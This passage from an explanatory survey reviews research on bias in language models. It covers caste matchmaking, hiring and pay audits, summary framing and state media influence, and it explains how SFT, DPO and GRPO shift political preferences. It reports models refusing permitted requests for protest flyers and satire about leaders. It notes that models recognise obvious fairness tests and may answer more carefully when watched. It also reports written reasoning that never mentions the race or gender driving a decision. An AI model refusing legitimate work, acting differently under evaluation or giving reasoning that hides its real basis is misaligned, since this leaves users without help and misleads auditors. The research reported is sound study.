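| Brahmin man | 9.76 | 7.08 | 6.90 | 6.56 | 6.45 |
| Dalit man | 5.76 | 6.10 | 6.11 | 6.67 | 9.57 |
| Brahmin woman | 8.18 | 5.35 | 4.94 | 4.54 | 4.11 |
| Dalit woman | 4.19 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4.64 | 8.23 |

Ratings dropped most when a marriage was outside the caste at all, and then tended to fall further with distance in the traditional caste order. Income made little difference. In ratings from a man's viewpoint, a woman at the lowest income level scored only 0.27 points lower for social acceptance than a woman at the highest. For the same two castes, GPT-5-nano and Gemini also rated a marriage higher when the man belonged to the higher caste than when the woman did, a preference found in classical Hindu texts.

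Gemini and Llama 4 also strongly favoured matches within a caste. Qwen's ratings varied much less, and its clearest pattern for social acceptance was a lower score for Dalits from every viewpoint. BharatGPT gave lower ratings whenever it took a Dalit's viewpoint, so tuning for Indian languages did not remove the hierarchy.

It is harder to tell whether the scores express the models' own preferences. The prompt is about a traditional family's likely reaction, and only about 5 per cent of marriages in a 2012 Indian survey were between castes. A low score may therefore be an accurate prediction of other people's prejudice, just as a page of mostly male "CEO" images may match the actual share of CEOs who are men. When Naik and colleagues told Llama 4 to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints, the gap between scores for same-caste and cross-caste matches fell from 1.61 to 1.08 points for male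 viewpoints. But they left the original request in place, so the model had conflicting instructions. Whatever the cause, a matchmaking site that ranked candidates by these scores would make Dalits less visible to users from other castes.

### Hiring audits

Audits of hiring disagree about which group the models favour. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 American job postings, with four pairs of applicants for each. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, two of them only weakly, and four showed no clear difference.

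Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, but 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender, though a single model is weak evidence about a whole generation. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they did not test this.

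Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in favour of black names, at 3.01 points. It gave different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or about 15 per cent, and roughly 60 per cent of those differences favoured the black name. Many were probably borderline cases in which any small change could have altered the answer, but the differences would still be a problem for the applicants.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. But comparing percentage points can mislead when one employer accepts far more applicants than another. In the 2004 experiment, few applicants got a callback, so the 50 per cent advantage for white names was a gap of only about 3 points. In the invented example above, a 2-point gap is an advantage of less than 4 per cent for white names.

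Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in interview rates when they made the task more realistic. In a simple test with an instruction not to discriminate, four downloadable models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black applicants. Across all their tests, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured black and female applicants. Removing language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

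When GPT-4o and two other commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when they were told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

They also found a way to reduce the bias inside the downloadable models. They averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction u in the network that tracks the group. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

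v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

This kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test. The edit also reduced bias when the CV's only racial cue was a link to a college, such as the historically black Morehouse. Because the researchers had derived the direction from separate texts, this is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used that inference.

Models' bias on pay can follow a different pattern from their bias on interviews. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV had 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Differences by race were less consistent.

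The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name and pronouns. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", and a recruiter could reasonably expect those roles to pay differently. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The overall figures therefore overstate how much the models penalise women for their gender.

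The most recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no clear bias. It tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two downloadable ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) on hiring, lending and emergency medical care. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, which was too small to be significant after that correction.

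This result is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and switched off the models' reasoning where they could. They did not add company descriptions or ask for only the top tenth of candidates. The newest models may be fairer, or they may show gaps only in the more realistic setting.

### When a summary changes a decision

None of these audits looks beyond the model's output, but an output causes harm only if someone acts on it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study that also measured people's choices. Abeer Alessa and colleagues had language models summarise product reviews and found that the summaries changed the sentiment in 26.5 per cent of cases. This framing bias concerns how the text presents a product, not how the model treats a group.

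The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62 per cent in relative terms, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

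That is a large effect, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive, so the 84 per cent does not apply to an average summary. The participants also stated an intention and spent no money, and the models were mostly small, with the older GPT-3.5 as the only commercial one. The experiment does show that people's choices can follow a distorted summary, including when the distortion has nothing to do with race or gender.

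### Do artificial tests exaggerate the harm?

Critics can object that matched-pair tests are unrealistic, because an employer seldom receives four identical CVs under different names, and that a model forced to rank them must choose on some arbitrary basis. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models tied the candidates every time the applications were otherwise identical, and did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

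The order in which candidates are listed can also distort the results. When the applications differed in quality, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. If an audit lists white names first more often, this advantage could therefore look like racial bias.

Artificial tests can also make a model look fairer than it is. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a test was for, the models identified obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time, but did so 2 per cent of the time when the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than it would in actual use. The results from Karvonen and Marks are the strongest evidence against the objection, because their simple tests missed gaps that appeared once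 they added ordinary details about an employer.

None of these studies, including those with realistic prompts, examined decisions by a tool that an employer was using. Even the tests by Karvonen and Marks generally lacked a detailed job description. In practice, a recruiter may correct a model's mistakes or follow its advice. A small gap could also matter more if many employers used the same model, because an applicant might face the same bias at each company. Software from Workday, which faces a discrimination lawsuit, screens applicants for a large share of big American companies. To measure the harm from such a product, an auditor would need to run matched applications through the employer's system and follow them to the final decision.

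## Can a government shape a model by controlling its press?

Governments plan a good deal of the political text in a corpus, whereas most of the stereotypes in it are unplanned. Some governments tell newspapers what to print and suppress what they dislike. They often leave the approved articles free to read online, while The New York Times and other publishers are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. A model could therefore pick up a government's slant even if its developer works in another country and has never dealt with that government.

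Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. Five concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries. The researchers accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six.

### State text in the corpus

The researchers searched the Chinese pages of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for wording from two collections of "state-coordinated" media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

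They measured copying by comparing sequences of five consecutive words:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in the first and second document. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and have 20 in common, the similarity is 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

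About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese pages in CulturaX. Among pages that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent, while pages about soccer or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so the state's wording had spread well beyond the sites that first published it. Most matching pages contained passages of official language rather than complete reprints.

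State-coordinated text is about 12 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia when copies of both are counted. Waight and her co-authors searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way as state text and found it in 0.13 per cent of pages, compared with 1.64 per cent for state-coordinated text. They also describe the 1.64 per cent as about 41 times the share of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that comparison is lopsided because it counts state text wherever someone copied it and Wikipedia only on its own site.

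CulturaX cannot show what OpenAI or Anthropic trains on, since neither company publishes its corpus. For the second study, the researchers therefore tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases from memory. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, with the temperature at zero, and compared the result with the real ending:

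distance = character changes needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text

An ending counted as memorised if its distance from the original was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven errors. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as that for ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rate fell by about half.

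Official slogans are probably not just easy to guess, because in a sample of CulturaX their openings had more varied continuations than the openings of ordinary phrases did. The test is good evidence that commercial models trained on this wording. But a model could have learned a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it, and memorizing a slogan need not affect the model's answers about the government.

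### Three versions of one model

In the third study, researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with downloadable weights and very little Chinese in its training data, and made three versions by continuing its pretraining on different sets of Chinese text. They trained the first on scripted articles and the second on unscripted news from the same state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths. They trained the third on ordinary CulturaX pages, after removing those that resembled state-coordinated media.

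The researchers then tuned every version and the original model on the same English examples of instructions and answers. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with the original's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

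This result would mean little without the other two versions, because any Chinese text might make a mostly English model more favourable to China. The ordinary web pages and the unscripted news both had some effect. The scripted articles had a larger effect than either, and only the extra effect can be due to the scripts. Even this may be an overestimate, because the researchers matched topics by broad categories such as business and finance, so a scripted article may have contained more about national leaders than the unscripted one they paired with it.

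After training on 64,000 documents, the three versions gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The version trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country. The one trained on unscripted news answered that China was not an autocracy but described its system as a hybrid, and the one trained on web pages still called it an autocratic state.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model, because the Chinese articles came at the end of pretraining, and recent text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. The effect was also smaller when the researchers translated the tuning examples into Chinese. They found the same general pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, so it does not depend on one model.

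### The same question in two languages

The scripted articles changed answers most when the questions were in Chinese. They had a weaker effect in Japanese, which shares some characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese, and also changed answers in English. If commercial models learned from state media in a similar way, their answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes researchers asking ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

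In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and the other to the same question in English. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language, and did not tell the assistants which was which. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

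The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more questions and more models. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The gap remained in the more capable models. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

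Questions written by researchers, such as whether a leader is a dictator, may not resemble what people ask. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. Every model tested again answered more favourably in Chinese.

This shows that ordinary users could encounter the slant, but it doesn't show that many of them do. The researchers found that only about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. About half of those requests were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, and about 30 per cent were for information or an opinion.

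### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. This threshold excluded languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which a slant would be hard to attribute to any one government. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

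Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so. The score is a rough measure of support for a government, since about one question in seven concerned an opposition politician. Only six of the countries were in the index's lowest category: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam.

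The researchers ran these audits between November 2023 and February 2025. The companies have since replaced those models, so the researchers repeated the work with models that were current when the paper appeared, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With China added as a thirty-eighth country, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. That is very strong, but it measures how closely the countries follow a line, not how large the differences are. Every model tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

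The repeat differed from the original. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, the researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, so DeepSeek's scores describe only the questions it answered in both languages.

The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases from memory. Larger models memorise more text of every kind, so this increase does not show that their developers used more state media. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, describes the increase as consistent with earlier research on model size. More relevantly, the models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

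### Other explanations

People's tendency to write well of their own country, whatever its government does, cannot be the whole explanation, because answers in Danish did not favour Denmark as much as answers in Vietnamese favoured Vietnam. Models may also write blander and more polite answers in languages they know less well, but this cannot explain much. When the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, they generally found no link between the tone of the answers and press freedom.

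Comparing against English could explain the pattern, since English-language writers may be unusually harsh about authoritarian governments. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison on a sample of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then Chinese. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese.

Translation could also distort the results, because each pair contained one original answer and one translation. Judges therefore compared each pair twice, once in each language, so that each answer appeared once in its original form. In the human test, questions not about China went through the same process, and the results were close to chance.

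A model acting as judge may be biased, particularly when GPT-4o rates its own answers. The human ratings best address this concern, although they cover only GPT-3.5. The researchers also used a sample of human labels to correct the automatic scores for China and the other countries in the fourth study, and the scores changed little. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave similar ratings to Claude's answers in the 37 countries, and a panel of six judges rated most of the newer models.

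Differences in post-training are harder to rule out because outsiders cannot see how companies tune commercial models. A developer might use fewer political examples in Vietnamese than in English, or the people who write the Chinese examples might be more careful about Xi. Either could make a model's answers differ between languages.

Waight and colleagues name two main limits. Their collections capture only part of the state's influence, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never saw state-controlled media. Censorship is especially hard to measure because it removes text and leaves nothing to match. Based on the studies, control of the press probably affects what commercial models say in the local language, but the studies do not show how much of the effect comes from articles a government wrote and how much from criticism it suppressed.

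A comparison between languages also misses any slant that is the same in both. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of the questions across both languages. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on model output, so policy may explain much of that difference.

A government's control of its press can influence language models even if the government never had them in mind. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence of deliberate attempts to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to try in future, if governments are not doing so already.

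### Refusing to criticise leaders

A model can also favour a government by declining to help its critics. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

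All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so neither the user's language nor a local law can explain the difference. The averages also combine models with very different refusal rates. The table gives the rates the board reports for eight of these models.

| Model | Permissive places (%) | Restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
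| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The board says it cannot determine whether the refusals come from training data, policy or both. But the refusals probably come from the models' weights, because the board used its own short system prompt, which told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and switched off the additional filters offered by the cloud companies that hosted the models. Chatbots with their own prompts and filters may behave differently.

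Pro-government text in the corpus is a poor explanation for most of the refusals. When the board asked for opinions, the models that answered were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer about Xi or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, yet it never recommended supporting any of the restrictive governments.

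The models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but 57 per cent of their explanations for that advice mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places. Such explanations are unreliable, but these suggest caution rather than approval. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception, as all 60 opinions it gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

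A policy of enforcing each country's laws doesn't fit the results well either. Turkey is on the board's list because it punishes criticism of the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. Suzor, a board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries". That may be true of the overall pattern, but it doesn't explain the results for Turkey or Taiwan.

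Post-training seems to matter a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and probably learned from similar text, yet one refused 30 per cent of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. The board suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some differences between places, while later tuning explains the more consistent behaviour. For example, models refused 94 per cent of requests to justify or satirise violence against leaders in permissive places and 92 per cent in restrictive ones.

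The most likely explanation is general caution from post-training combined with training data that links some places with danger, as may be the case with the Thai king. Researchers could test this on Llama 4 Maverick or the DeepSeek models, which have downloadable weights, by comparing a base model with its tuned version. If the base model already assigned a lower probability to criticism of Xi than to criticism of Trump, the difference would have come from the data. If the difference appeared only after tuning, the developer's choices would be the more likely cause.

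## Does tuning after pretraining remove, preserve or amplify a bias?

In experiments that compare a base model with its tuned version, tuning has removed biases, left them in place, strengthened them and created new ones. The result depends on the training method, the content of the examples and which bias the researchers measure. Developers have three main training methods, which they often use in sequence.

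### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. If most of the example answers about immigration are supportive, the model learns to give supportive answers, even if nobody chose the examples for that reason.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed this process in base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, to checkpoints saved during tuning, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers compared two public sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and 72.3 per cent of its answers on these topics were neutral. Alpaca contains examples written by a language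 model, and 67 per cent of its answers were supportive.

Developers use the WildChat and Alpaca datasets to teach models to follow instructions. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability was near its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. A company that trains on WildChat could therefore copy GPT-3.5's habit of avoiding political questions without ever discussing immigration.

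### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Its loss, or penalty, is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(c) / π₀(c)] − β log [π(r) / π₀(r)] )

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model gives the chosen and rejected answers, and π₀(c) and π₀(r) are the probabilities from a frozen copy made before this stage began. The first term grows as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The number β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1.

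If both answers start with a probability of 0.30, the ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then raises the chosen answer to 0.60 and lowers the rejected one to 0.15, and β is 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. The loss falls to about 0.63, so training keeps moving the probabilities in that direction.

Human raters' opinions can enter tuning when they choose between two answers. A rater may pick an answer because it is clearer, but if the clearer answers also tend to favour immigration, the model being tuned can learn to favour immigration as well as to write clearly. In many public datasets a language model chooses instead, so the opinions are partly those it learned from its own training.

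If both answers in a preference pair take the same position on immigration, training on the pair teaches the model little about which position to prefer. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, differed mainly in style. Training on these pairs usually changed the models' positions much less than fine-tuning had. The paper calls the changes minimal, which understates them for some topics. On climate change, for example, SimPO, a method similar to DPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

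The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that did disagree, one for immigration and one against, for 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was the chosen one, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. DPO can therefore change a model's position substantially if the paired answers disagree, but it works better in the direction the model already leans.

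### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a score, called a reward, for each. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually gets the score from a second model that developers trained on human raters' choices. The method also penalises the model being tuned for moving too far from its starting point. That penalty probably explains why the method hardly changed the views the models expressed on immigration, even with the pairs that disagreed.

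Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several answers to the same request with one another. For each answer i, it calculates

advantage = (reward of answer i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and six receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.58 for the six good answers and −1.73 for the two bad ones. Training makes the tokens in the good answers more likely and those in the bad answers less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. If all eight answers receive the same reward, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that request.

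Rewards can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from a judgement about quality. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles written by the developer. The opinions of the people who wrote the principles then matter more than those of individual raters, although the model still has to interpret the text.

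### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how each method affects a known imbalance. They used OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with the answers broken down by group. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

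The researchers used half of the questions for training and wrote 25 reworded versions of each, which gave 2,500 training examples for party. They built eleven versions of the training set, in which the share of examples using one group's majority answer ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. SFT trained the model to imitate this answer, DPO trained it to prefer the answer, and GRPO rewarded it for giving the answer.

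One study trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) with five sequences of tuning methods. All five began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the base models could not yet answer in the required format and picked the first option almost every time. One sequence used only SFT, and the others added direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. Only the final stage of each sequence used imbalanced data, and any earlier stages used a balanced set.

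Two scores describe the result. The agreement score counts how often the model's answer matches each group's majority answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score compares this with p, the share of group 1's opinions in the training set:

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5

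Suppose 70 per cent of the training examples give Democratic answers, and the tuned model matches the Democratic majority on 90 of 100 questions and the Republican majority on the other 10. Its agreement score is 0.90 and its amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If it matched the Democratic majority on only 60 questions, its amplification would be −0.10, because its answers would still lean Democratic but less than the training examples did.

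The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight unbalanced mixtures from 10 to 90 per cent. A model that always sided with the larger group would score 25. "Covered" questions are the half whose reworded versions appeared in training, and the rest are "uncovered".

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
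| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions the training covered, every path amplified the imbalance on average. Of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path, the only exception was Qwen3 on education when DPO came last. The models also moved towards the larger group on questions the training didn't cover, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

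Amplification was weakest on the training paths that ended in GRPO, perhaps because GRPO provides no further training signal when a model gives the same answer in all eight samples. DPO can still provide one because its preference pairs are fixed in advance.

Training the models to write out their reasoning before choosing also reduced amplification. The models still took on the majority's preference, but their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the training set.

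The pattern held when the researchers trained all the weights of a smaller model instead of a small added set, and when they started from models that companies had already tuned. It also held after SFT when they mixed the opinions with five times as many general-knowledge questions, which is closer to ordinary practice.

### How far the amplification is real

Some of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only the option with the highest probability. A model that had learned a 70 to 30 split perfectly would give the majority answer a probability of 0.70 on every question, but this scoring would count it as choosing that answer every time, for an agreement score of 1.00. If its answers were drawn at random at a temperature of 1, it would give the minority answer three times in ten. The same effect occurs when a model chooses between "he" and "she" after "The professor said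 that".

SFT seems to produce models that spread probability across the options. After SFT on a balanced set, the models' confidence was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). Adding DPO raised it to about 0.7, and DPO followed by GRPO raised it above 0.9. Random sampling would therefore restore much of the variety after SFT alone, but much less after the later stages.

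When Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring with full probabilities, amplification shrank but did not disappear. This check is weaker than it appears because it compares the model with the groups' actual survey answers, which were often similar. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement, and the model agrees with probability 0.70, the same rate as in its training set. The model is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, so it gets the maximum score of 1.00 even though it has not amplified the bias in that set.

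It is also unclear how far the models learned opinions. When the researchers listed the same options in reverse order, the models' preference usually reversed too, as it would if a model had learned to answer "1" rather than to support, say, stricter gun laws. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect on most paths. A learned preference for certain numbers may partly explain the results on uncovered questions. For religion, the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number on 67 per cent of the covered questions, so a general preference for high numbers could look like an evangelical outlook. Models tuned by companies are also sensitive to the order of options, so the problem affects multiple-choice surveys of chatbots in general.

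### Restoring balance

A developer may want to use further tuning to undo a model's preference for one group. To test whether this works, the researchers made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each further on every mixture.

In all three models, a second round of SFT restored balance from every starting point, as long as 40 to 60 per cent of the new examples were Democratic. DPO on balanced examples left the models close to where they had started. It brought a strongly Republican model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the examples were Democratic.

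Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. With DPO first and GRPO last, no mixture could restore balance for 4 of the 11 starting points with Llama, 5 with Qwen3 and 8 with OLMo 2. This path also amplified imbalances least, so a method that adds little bias may also be poor at removing it. GRPO may struggle to remove a bias because it rewards only answers the model generates. If the model never gives the Democratic answer, training can't reinforce it. SFT avoids this problem because it supplies the answer.

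The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO and GRPO because the researchers set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, 40 times higher for SFT. Lower rates are common for DPO and GRPO, so the results may well reflect ordinary practice, but they do not show that DPO could never have the same effect as SFT.

Even a successful correction may not last. Some models with three stages of training began with a Republican preference and ended with a Democratic one. When the researchers removed half of the last stage's change to the weights, 57 per cent of these models' Democratic answers flipped to Republican, compared with 6 per cent for models that had favoured Democrats throughout. Further tuning on 40 examples of Republican answers flipped 83 per cent of Democratic answers in the models that had switched preference and 28 per cent in those that had not. A deployer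 that tunes a model for its own product could therefore undo a developer's correction by accident, although these 40 examples were deliberately one-sided.

### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often make a small model by training it on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether political and religious preferences pass from this "teacher" to its "student" when the answers are unrelated to politics or religion. They chose pairs of teachers with opposite preferences and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from one of three tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, or puzzles about what a word refers to. They then trained three small models on the answers and asked them the survey questions.

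Students differed in the same direction as their teachers, but by much less. On covered questions, the agreement scores of opposed teachers were 62.8 points apart on average. The gap between their students averaged 5.6 points for OLMo 2 1B, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B.

The word puzzles have numbered options, like the survey, so a student could have picked up a habit of answering "1" or "2". One teacher chose "1" for 95 per cent of the puzzles and another for 13 per cent. But a gap also appeared after training on arithmetic, where the teacher writes out a solution instead of choosing an option. The effect is too small to make a student's politics match its teacher's, but it means that a company cannot assume a set of maths answers is neutral just because it contains only maths.

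### Opinions can change while stereotypes stay

Tuning moved agreement scores from almost 0 to almost 1 in these experiments, whereas Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores barely changed during post-training. The results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Agreement scores record which option a model picks when asked for its opinion, while stereotype scores record which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability without being asked a question. Training a model to answer "stricter" to a question about gun laws is unlikely to change the probability of "she" after "nurse" much.

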